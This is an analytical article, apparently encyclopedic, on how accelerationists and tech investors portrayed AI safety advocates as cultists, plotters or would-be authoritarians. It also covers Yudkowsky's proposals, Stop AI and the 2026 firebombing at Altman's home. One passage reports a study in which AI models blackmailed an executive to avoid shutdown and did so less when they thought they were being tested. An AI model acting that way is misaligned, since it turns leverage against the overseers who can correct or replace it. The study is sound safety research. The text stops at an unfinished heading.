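# How accelerationists and tech investors portrayed AI safety advocates as dangerous extremists

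## The people, the proposals and the events behind the dispute

AI safety advocates argue that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that preventing it will take research, regulation or a halt to AI development. Accelerationists hold that AI should advance as fast as possible, with few or no restrictions. Since 2023, some accelerationists and technology investors have described safety advocates as a cult, would-be authoritarians and a source of violence. They usually call these advocates "doomers". The accusations raise the difficult question of whether believing that AI may kill everyone commits a person to extreme acts.

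### The two camps in 2023

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its GPT-4 model in mid-March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not do so quickly. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures in the first days, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000. No leading laboratory paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, a few weeks before the letter.

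A second text followed at the end of May, when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of the three leading Western laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman had not signed the call for a pause. The statement contained no policy proposal, which helps explain how people building the technology could sign alongside people who wanted it stopped.

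The term "AI safety advocate" covers a wide range of people, and those who agree about the danger have often disagreed about what to do. An accusation that fits one signatory may not apply to most of the others.

The critics were a mixed group too. The best-known investor among them was Marc Andreessen, cofounder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who made his case in essays from June 2023 onward. The loudest critics online belonged to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter and in newsletters in 2022. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, was then posting under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Verdon and his allies argued that the growth of intelligence and energy use follows from the physics of living systems, and that trying to hold it back is futile and harmful. Some critics considered extinction by AI science fiction, while others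 accepted some risk but feared regulation more, because it could leave a few companies or governments in sole control of the technology.

### Existential risk, p(doom) and expected value

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A world in which people survive but can never again govern themselves would count, but a terrible war from which civilization recovers would not.

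"P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Public figures have given estimates from well under 1 percent to above 95 percent. These estimates are judgments, since there are no past cases to count, and two people who give the same number may have different time spans or disasters in mind.

Expected-value reasoning turns such a number into a decision by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If someone puts the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 percent, then with about eight billion people alive, that comes to 400 million expected deaths. A policy that cut the risk from 5 percent to 4 would save 80 million lives in expectation. Counting future generations makes the figure far larger. Accelerationists can use the same method to argue against delay, because if AI is going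 to cure major diseases, each year of delay also causes deaths.

The critics' worry is understandable, because when everyone's life is at stake, the harm from almost any act can seem small by comparison. But a high p(doom) isn't enough for the calculation to favor an act. The act must also lower the risk, by enough to outweigh its harms and its chances of backfiring.

### What Yudkowsky proposed in TIME

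The most quoted document in the dispute is *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), an article that appeared on March 29, 2023, the day news of the pause letter spread. Eliezer Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and had been writing about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In it, he called the six-month pause better than nothing and said he respected those who had signed the letter, but he had not signed because he thought it understated the problem and asked for too little.

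He argued that building an AI much smarter than people, under anything like current conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Engineers normally learn from failure, but he thought nobody would survive a first failure here to learn from it. In his view, progress in making AI systems capable was far ahead of progress in making them safe or even understanding them, no laboratory had a workable plan for closing the gap, and six months was not enough time to close it.

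From this he drew a policy in several parts:

- an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs (the long computations that produce the most powerful models), with no exceptions for governments or militaries
- the closure of all large clusters of GPUs, the chips that do this work
- a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a system, which would come down over the years as training methods grew more efficient
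- international agreements to stop the banned work from moving abroad, and tracking of every GPU sold

The next passage, on enforcement, made the article notorious. Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations than of the moratorium being violated" and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

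He then wrote that diplomats should say explicitly that preventing extinction by AI is "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and that allied nuclear powers are "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Retellings of these lines have tended to change their meaning. The article proposed that states use conventional strikes to enforce an announced ban, and asked them to accept some risk that a strike would escalate into nuclear war. It did not propose a nuclear strike or ask private citizens to attack anything.

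Softening the passage would be just as wrong. The country to be attacked is outside the agreement, so the ban would bind states that had never consented to it. Yudkowsky also said plainly that a full nuclear exchange would be a lesser evil than extinction by AI, presumably because some people would survive it. He did not expect governments to adopt any of this, and wrote that he and his partner would regard such a change of policy as a miracle that might let their young daughter live.

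A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing the day after it was published. The article also alarmed some readers who shared Yudkowsky's fears. On the forum of the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work, one commenter took it as a reason to be more serious about rejecting naive utilitarian reasoning.

### PauseAI, Stop AI and the lockdown of November 2025

Protest groups formed around these ideas within weeks. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in spring 2023. The group wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful systems until someone knows how to build them safely. It lobbies politicians, holds demonstrations and requires volunteers to stay within the law.

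Stop AI grew out of a split over that last rule. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 to practice civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and without violence and accepting arrest. The group demands a permanent ban, not just a pause. In February 2025 police arrested protesters who had locked the front doors of OpenAI's office in San Francisco's Mission Bay district. Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices that September. In November a member of the group's legal defense team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on a theater stage with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. Fortune (2026) reported that Reichstadter was back in San Francisco County Jail in early December, accused of violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

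During an internal dispute in November, Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, and reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Shortly before 4 a.m. on November 21, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Later that day, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. An employee wrote on the company's Slack that an activist from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had been on the premises before, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, which drew on reporting by Wired.

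Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a critic's account of the same day, adds that the activist may have tried to acquire weapons. It also quotes a senior member of OpenAI's security team, who told staff there was "no indication of active threat activity" while the assessment continued. OpenAI told employees to remove their badges when leaving and to avoid clothes with its logo.

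Stop AI publicly named Kirchner the next day. It said it had expelled him and warned the police and the AI companies' security teams, and it repeated its commitment to nonviolence. The lockdown and the expulsion are documented, but the threat remains an allegation, and no attack followed. Kirchner disappeared, and Fortune reported in mid-April 2026 that he was still missing. Stop AI said at that point that it had removed both of its founders in 2025.

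### The attack of April 10, 2026

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, a Molotov cocktail set fire to the top of a driveway gate at Sam Altman's property in the Russian Hill district of San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from the Houston area, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. He was attending community college and working part-time at a pizzeria. His lawyers have publicly spoken mostly about his state of mind and the severity of the charges.

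The fullest version of the prosecution's case is a sworn affidavit by an FBI agent, who only had to show probable cause. In *Criminal Complaint*, Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama traveled from Texas and, at about 3:37 a.m., threw the lit device at two neighboring houses that Altman owns. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff there reported that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Surveillance cameras recorded events at both sites. According to the affidavit, officers took incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document from him.

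The document had three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", carried Moreno-Gama's name and stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. It listed what appeared to be the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. Its author wrote that, since he was going to urge others to kill, "I must lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". The second part discussed "our impending extinction" through AI. The third was a letter telling Altman, if he lived, to take his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar text to people at his former college on the same day. Villalobos writes that Moreno-Gama "apparently authored" the document, and no court has yet ruled on whether he did.

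Two sets of prosecutors brought charges on April 13:

| | State case | Federal case |
|---|---|---|
| Main charges | Two counts of attempted murder; arson of the gate; attempted arson; several counts over incendiary and destructive devices; attempted criminal threats | Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives; possession of an unregistered firearm (in law, the incendiary device) |
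| Possible sentence | 19 years to life | 5 to 20 years on the first charge; up to 10 on the second |

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also alleges that the defendant brought a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets from Texas, and chose an hour when his victim would be asleep. Newsday (2026) reported that officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

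Neither office has charged him with terrorism. The federal prosecutor Craig Missakian raised the possibility in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

The prosecution and defense disagree most sharply about Moreno-Gama's mental state. At the first state hearing, on April 14, his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" and said he had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins saw no evidence of mental illness and said he "understood what he believed his mission to be",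 as quoted in Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in the state case on May 5.

In June it emerged that police were looking for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a young woman, whom investigators had not identified, phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. Two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a firearm in a room registered to him. The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy, and the charges name nobody else.

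This incident is often confused with a separate one. Early on Sunday, April 12, someone fired a shot from a moving vehicle outside Altman's home, and police later arrested two suspects, The Advocate reported. Moreno-Gama was already in custody.

The state case had not reached trial when he appeared in court on July 8, 2026. The court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a judge suspends a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment. His lawyers had been seeking diversion in June, but Ward told reporters they were not pursuing it for now. She said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now getting treatment. The judge set August 19 for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail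 at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

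## The charge that AI safety is a cult serving private interests

A week after the heads of the leading laboratories signed the 2023 statement on extinction, Andreessen (2023) argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that the public should dismiss such warnings. He published the essay on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He told the podcaster Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", according to Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

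### Moral panic, Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen starts by claiming that AI is a computer program that people own and control, like any other. He describes alarm about AI as a moral panic, a social contagion that convinces people a new technology will destroy the world or society. He writes that electric lighting, cars and radio all set off such panics. He grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern.

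Past false alarms are a reason to doubt the next alarm, but how strong a reason depends on how many past alarms proved correct. Andreessen relies on the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old fears about technology. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a technology, and where the archive recorded those people. Public health experts correctly predicted harm from leaded gasoline in the 1920s.

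Andreessen also asks who gains from the panic, using a distinction from economics. "Baptists" sincerely believe that society needs a new restriction to prevent disaster. "Bootleggers" support the same restriction because they profit from it, as sellers of illegal alcohol did under Prohibition. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who truly believe in existential risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want a cartel of government-approved companies, protected from startups and open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the American banking reform of 2010, after which, he writes, the "too big to fail" banks grew much larger.

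The terms come from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle. Yandle wanted to know why costly and clumsy regulations survive, and his example was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws in public, bootleggers gain customers, and regulators are content because the rule is easy to administer. Yandle thought such alliances did best where there was a real public concern to address, and he did not claim that the Baptists were wrong about alcohol. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he described his theory as "perhaps novel but crude".

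Andreessen also stretches the theory by writing that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. Yandle's bootlegger profits from the rule itself, because it shuts out competitors. A salaried safety researcher gains from continued worry, and might lose the job if a ban on advanced AI succeeded. This financial interest gives the researcher no particular reason to want a cartel. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen offered as evidence of paid attacks and found a Stanford project that reported many benefits of AI alongside some causes for concern.

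### Whether a machine can have goals

Andreessen accepts that attacking motives is not enough, and he also argues that the idea of extinction by AI is a category error. Evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, he says, whereas AI is mathematics and code. It "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", he writes, because it is not alive, and it will not come alive any more than a toaster will.

Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm, criticized this sentence for containing a remarkable number of questionable assumptions. The main one concerns the word "goal", which can mean either a felt desire or an outcome that a system steers toward, changing its actions when something gets in the way. A program may well lack felt desires, but a chess program, which is not alive, still pursues checkmate well enough to beat any human player. The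 argument for existential risk requires only goals of the second kind.

Laboratories can test AI models for dangerous behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed 16 leading models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, the model had access to company email and learned from it that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs, and several competitors' models did so in roughly 80 percent or more. In a separate version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55 percent of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those in which it said it was in a test.

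The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few gentler options, and Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use. The result is far from extinction, but it shows that "not alive" does not imply "no goals", at least for goals that show up in behavior.

Andreessen also objects that his opponents' position is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. Parts of the position are testable, such as the claim that models will sometimes act against their operators to avoid replacement. But there is no agreed test for whether such behavior would lead to everyone's death, and nobody can run the full experiment safely, so his question about the danger zone is fair. His own predictions are no more scientific, though. He names no observation that would persuade him that AI was dangerous, and he writes that technology "doesn't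 destroy jobs and never will".

### Three motives and a borrowed definition

Andreessen says he would normally avoid questioning people's motives, but he does so here because he finds the position so extreme and says its supporters already call for violence. He offers three explanations.

Andreessen begins with people who build AI and warn about it. He suggests that those who call their own invention a threat to humanity are boasting about its importance. He cites John von Neumann, who reportedly said of Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb that "some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". "Watch their actions, not their words", Andreessen advises. This is his best point about motives, because people who say a product may kill everyone and keep building it owe an explanation. They usually answer that others would build it anyway and that careful developers should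 stay in front, a belief that also serves the financial interests of anyone with shares in an AI laboratory.

His next explanation is that AI safety experts are "paid to be doomers", and his last is that AI risk has become a cult. He writes that California has produced thousands of cults, from harmless ones to the Manson Family, and that the dangerous ones tend to end in violence. To argue that AI risk belongs among them, he takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of the world, and inserts his own terms in brackets.

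| Part of the definition | What Andreessen inserts |
|---|---|
| A group or movement | "AI risk doomers" |
| A coming fundamental transformation of society | The arrival of AI |
| A change in all things afterward | AI utopia, dystopia or the end of the world |
| Dramatic events, which alone can change the world | AI bans, airstrikes on datacenters, nuclear strikes on unregulated AI |
| A group of the devout who bring about the change or survive it | Nothing |
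| A new, purified world | "AI bans" |
| A reward for believers | Recognition that they were right all along |

Some of this fits, since many safety advocates do expect AI to transform everything within their lifetimes, and some think only drastic measures can prevent disaster. Other entries are weak. Yudkowsky's article proposed conventional airstrikes, so "nuclear strikes on unregulated AI" misstates the most extreme text available. A ban on AI appears as both the dramatic event and the purified world that follows it. The row Andreessen leaves empty also matters a good deal, because the faithful in an apocalypse cult usually survive the disaster, while safety advocates who fear extinction expect to die with everyone else.

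The method is also too permissive, because it fits accelerationists, who expect the same transformation, expect abundance after it, and think history will vindicate those who believed. *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, compared Andreessen's writing to an older faith in engineering. Both treat opponents as champions of ignorance, though the older faith glorified the state and Andreessen's glorifies markets. Even a sympathetic reader who shared the manifesto from Andreessen's Substack newsletter asked whether the ideology was "slowly moving toward religion status".

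### "A form of murder"

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published that October, widened the attack from people who fear AI to a set of related ideas. Under the heading "The Enemy", it describes a sixty-year campaign "against technology and against life" and lists the campaign's names, starting with "existential risk" and including "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". Its closing list of "Patron Saints" includes Beff Jezos. Andreessen writes that he and his allies are not utopians and that their philosophy is not political. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputes both statements.

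Marc Andreessen writes in his manifesto that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and he promises to explain to people captured by these ideas that their fears are unwarranted. Yet a few lines away he accuses fashionable elites of a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering and death, and he describes the people captured by these ideas as full of resentment and rage. Those lines seem to criticize people as well as ideas. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he had a powerful case about the harm of slowing innovation but weakened it by adding an enemies list.

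That case rests on two sentences. He writes that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that it is "a form of murder" when people die because an AI that could have saved them was kept from being built.

Both sides appeal to the lives at stake, so a reader can compare their claims using expected value. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent every death on Earth, about 60 million a year. A year's delay would then lead to 60 million deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by eight billion). If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the delay would need to lower the risk by just 0.075 points. If the delay did nothing to reduce the risk, it would only lead to more deaths, as Andreessen says. The disagreement is therefore about how much danger there is and whether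 a delay would reduce it, and people who call a delay "murder" assume an answer to both questions.

Andreessen's language is also strong for someone who accuses others of extremism. If people who slow AI are murderers, and millions of lives depend on stopping them, a reader could draw the same drastic conclusions that critics fear people will draw from believing AI could cause extinction. Andreessen draws none of them and proposes persuasion, as most safety advocates do.

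### From cult to corporate plot

By 2025 a White House adviser was making the charge of self-interest. That October, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Donald Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to their own advantage. He said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

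The dispute seems to have grown out of Senate Bill 53, a California law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder noted that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while OpenAI said after its passage that it could "live with it". This fits poorly with the cartel theory, under which the large companies should have supported such a law. Startups also have little to fear from it, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Sacks could still answer that one state law encourages the other states to pass their own, and that only large companies can afford to comply with all of them.

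In August 2026 Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

The argument became much louder in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks had suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that he had described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to growing competition from open-source AI. Trump called the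 alarm a hoax and asked why chief executives would want regulations that could cripple their own companies. His objection conflicts with Sacks's theory, which assumes that those regulations would help the companies.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in October with *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), which argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, and that the company leaders were worried before they had companies. To support the first claim, he cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half of the researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it powerless in some similarly lasting and serious way, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a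 higher priority.

The survey is good evidence that concern extends well beyond people with a laboratory to promote, but weaker evidence about the danger itself. Someone who answers 10 percent thinks the catastrophe probably won't happen, and people who are skilled at building AI systems aren't necessarily skilled at forecasting their effects. The results also varied with the question's wording. In the 2023 edition, the share who gave at least 10 percent ranged from 38 to 51 percent across different versions of the question.

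Alexander's evidence about the leaders is a long written debate about the dangers of superintelligence between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others from October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avert an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money. This history makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell a product, though his company's interests may still influence which rules he now supports.

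Alexander also overstates one example when he says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak freely. Alexander has a stake in the argument because he co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI catastrophe, with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI employees he cites.

### What money can show

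If an advocate would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it should leave a listener's estimate of the danger unchanged. A motive can make someone's testimony worthless as evidence, but it can't turn that testimony into evidence for the opposite view, and it has no bearing on an experiment that others can repeat.

People who speak against their own interests are more informative. Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. These sacrifices show that they were sincere, though sincere people are often wrong.

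Andreessen's test also applies to him. He ends the 2023 essay by saying that his firm is "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as it can. Three months earlier, the firm had led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) appears alongside announcements of investments in two more AI companies, Cognition and TypeSafe AI. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* argued that leaving decisions about AI to markets, as the manifesto proposes, favors venture capitalists. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* made the same point about the interests of Sacks, who earned much of his fortune by investing in technology companies.

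The industry has also put money into elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. This network of political committees opposes strict AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor safeguards.

Safety groups depend on a few very rich donors. The largest has been Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk, mostly from the fortune of the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, as was Jaan Tallinn, who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, the group that organized the pause letter. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Reid Hoffman had defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and had disclosed that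 his firm owned a stake in it.

Both sides therefore have bootleggers, in Andreessen's loose sense of the word, but their interests differ. A venture capital firm with holdings across the industry loses from almost any rule that slows the industry down. A donor with shares in Anthropic might gain from rules that burden its rivals, but would lose heavily from the indefinite halt that Yudkowsky and PauseAI want. The theory of regulatory capture has some force against a laboratory that lobbies for licensing, but very little against people who want to close the laboratories.

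### Whether "cult" still fits

In ordinary use, a cult is a small group that defers to a leader, cuts its members off from outsiders and makes it hard to leave. Parts of the early AI safety community in the San Francisco Bay Area gave some grounds for the comparison. Many members lived together, worked for organizations with the same few funders, and learned to think about AI from Yudkowsky's writings. In a group like that, people can mistake agreement among friends for independent confirmation.

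The description fits the wider view much less well. Amodei and Sam Altman run competing companies, have strong commercial reasons to disagree with Yudkowsky, and reject his call for a halt. Hinton and Bengio became fearful only after long careers helping to create the technology. By September 2026 the heads of leading laboratories were publicly urging restraint, and more than half of the researchers in Grace's survey had already given the danger at least a one-in-ten chance. Experts who share this belief could still be wrong, but it is no longer confined to a small, closed group.

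Andreessen had an answer to this in 2023, when he wrote that the cult had "pulled in" some actual industry experts. But if every eminent person who comes to share the fear counts as evidence of the cult's reach, no pattern of belief could count against the theory. It therefore fails the test of falsifiability he set for his opponents. It is also in tension with the charge of a corporate plot, because it implies that safety advocates sincerely believe their warnings, which plotters would not have to.

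His more recent objection is easier to check. According to a16z's summary of the April 2026 conversation, he argued that a world of eight billion people is messy and slow to adapt, so change will come more slowly than either utopians or "doomers" expect.

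## The charge that AI safety leads to authoritarian control

People can be sincere and right about a danger and still propose a remedy that does great harm. Suppose anyone with enough chips could build a machine that ends the world. Persuading most developers to stop would achieve little, because a single holdout could kill everyone. Somebody would have to find out who owns the chips in every country and what they are doing with them, and have enough force to stop anyone building such a machine. An institution with those powers could use them for other purposes, and might have no rival strong enough to restrain it.

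Safety advocates have reason to take this argument seriously, because a permanent world dictatorship would itself be an existential risk.

### Why Verdon wants power spread out

Verdon announced e/acc under his pseudonym in a May 2022 tweet, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) argued that central control fails. In its account, planners work from poor information because reports lose detail as they move up a hierarchy. Even total surveillance, a "CCP-style panopticon", wouldn't be enough, because a society is too complex for any model that people can understand. The paper also argued that anyone who corrupts the few people at the top corrupts the whole system.

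Their case for variety draws on the biologist Ronald Fisher, who showed that selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members vary more in fitness. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* applies this to companies, technologies and forms of government. The argument is reasonable for markets but doesn't help much with extinction, because selection works by removing failures while others survive, and extinction would leave no survivors.

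In a live Twitter discussion in March 2023, Verdon complained of people who would "give the keys to a few hall monitors", according to diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He was anonymous until Forbes identified him that December, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. He said that powerful people now knew where to apply pressure to silence him.

Verdon made the argument at length soon afterward, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. "Safety is just the perfect cover for centralization of power", he told Fridman. He argued that however safe the world became, someone could demand full surveillance in exchange for one more decimal place of safety. He said that frightened people give up control more readily, which makes fear useful to anyone who wants to govern them. He claimed only that the safety movement could become corrupt, not that it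 already was.

Verdon's remedy, which he borrows from his earlier work on quantum computers, is to spread out power over AI. Engineers spread each piece of information across many of a quantum computer's fragile components so that one fault can't destroy it. As an example of concentrated power, he cited OpenAI in November 2023, when a few board members dismissed Altman and nearly brought down the company before he returned.

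Spreading power out works when one part can fail without bringing down the rest. If a hundred developers each had an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing human extinction, humanity would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving the year (0.99 to the hundredth power). With only five such developers, the chance would be about 95 percent. But a would-be dictator could seize five developers more easily than a hundred. Spreading power out therefore protects against tyranny but may increase the risk of extinction.

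Verdon thinks tyranny is far more likely than extinction. He told Fridman that history is full of people who did horrible things with concentrated power, while fears of extinction come from films. He says that when he asks "doomers" to trace the steps to catastrophe, he very often finds one that is physically impossible or highly unlikely. If tyranny is that much more likely, spreading power out is the safer choice.

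He made his fullest recent statement in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 Manifold interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. He said a halt would require control of "every ounce of compute" and of every person trying to build a computer in a basement, and that governments would have to "ban whole branches of knowledge". He added that central power attracts the people who most want it, so even a good leader could lose the institution to a worse one. He said he "would rather die than let that outcome happen", referring to the world state he feared.

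Instead he proposes a "Second Amendment" for computing power, modeled on the American right to bear arms. He had also discussed the idea in Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). In his view, not everyone would need a supercomputer, but the gap in computing power between individuals and institutions should be small enough that neither could dominate the other.

Verdon's practical position is milder than his slogans. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for the harm it does, and he expected independent auditors to appear because customers would want them. By 2026 he had come to think that a balance between central and dispersed control was important and some regulation might eventually be acceptable, though he preferred none for now.

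Verdon has a harder time explaining how markets will keep power dispersed. In the Hsu interview he complained about a clash between Anthropic and the Trump administration over the company's Fable and Mythos models, and said it would not have happened if OpenAI's and xAI's models had been as capable as Mythos. TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 875 transcript* (2026) opens with the host announcing that the US government had banned the most powerful model available. One company had pulled ahead in a market with few rules, and a government whose AI policy Verdon generally supports had intervened, without any treaty or world state. The episode bears out his warning about concentration, but it also suggests that light regulation doesn't prevent it.

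### Thought police and the Antichrist

Andreessen's version of the charge is mostly about speech. In his 2023 essay for a16z, he used "AI alignment" to mean efforts to stop AI from producing hate speech and misinformation. Researchers usually use the term to mean getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and many of them study it because they fear that AI could cause human extinction.

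He grants that every society restricts some speech. But he argues that on social media, each rule against terrible content led governments and activists to demand more restrictions, with the support of "authoritarian hall monitors". He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and so thinks that whoever sets the limits on its output will have far more influence than any social media censor. He concludes by urging readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI".

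The worry about influence is sound. If billions of people get their information from a few chatbots, the companies that train those chatbots can shape what people believe, and governments can pressure the companies. But this is an objection to controlling what AI systems say, which a limit on the size of training runs doesn't do. Companies also choose their chatbots' values whether or not the companies are regulated.

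Peter Thiel, an investor who cofounded PayPal and the data analysis company Palantir, put the charge in religious terms. In four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, he argued that the Antichrist, the deceiver who rules the world in Christian prophecy, would come to power by promising peace and safety from existential risks. The Washington Post, which obtained recordings, reported that he named Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples of such a figure. Thiel was once a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

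Theology aside, Thiel claims that fear of catastrophe makes people accept a world state. Emergencies do often enlarge governments, and some of the new powers outlast the emergency. Thiel also took the risk of catastrophe seriously, and told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he wanted a path between Armageddon and the Antichrist. But a surveillance state needs tools as well as frightened citizens, and Douthat pointed out that a world dictator might find Palantir's products very useful. Thiel said that this was not what he was building.

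### What Bostrom wrote

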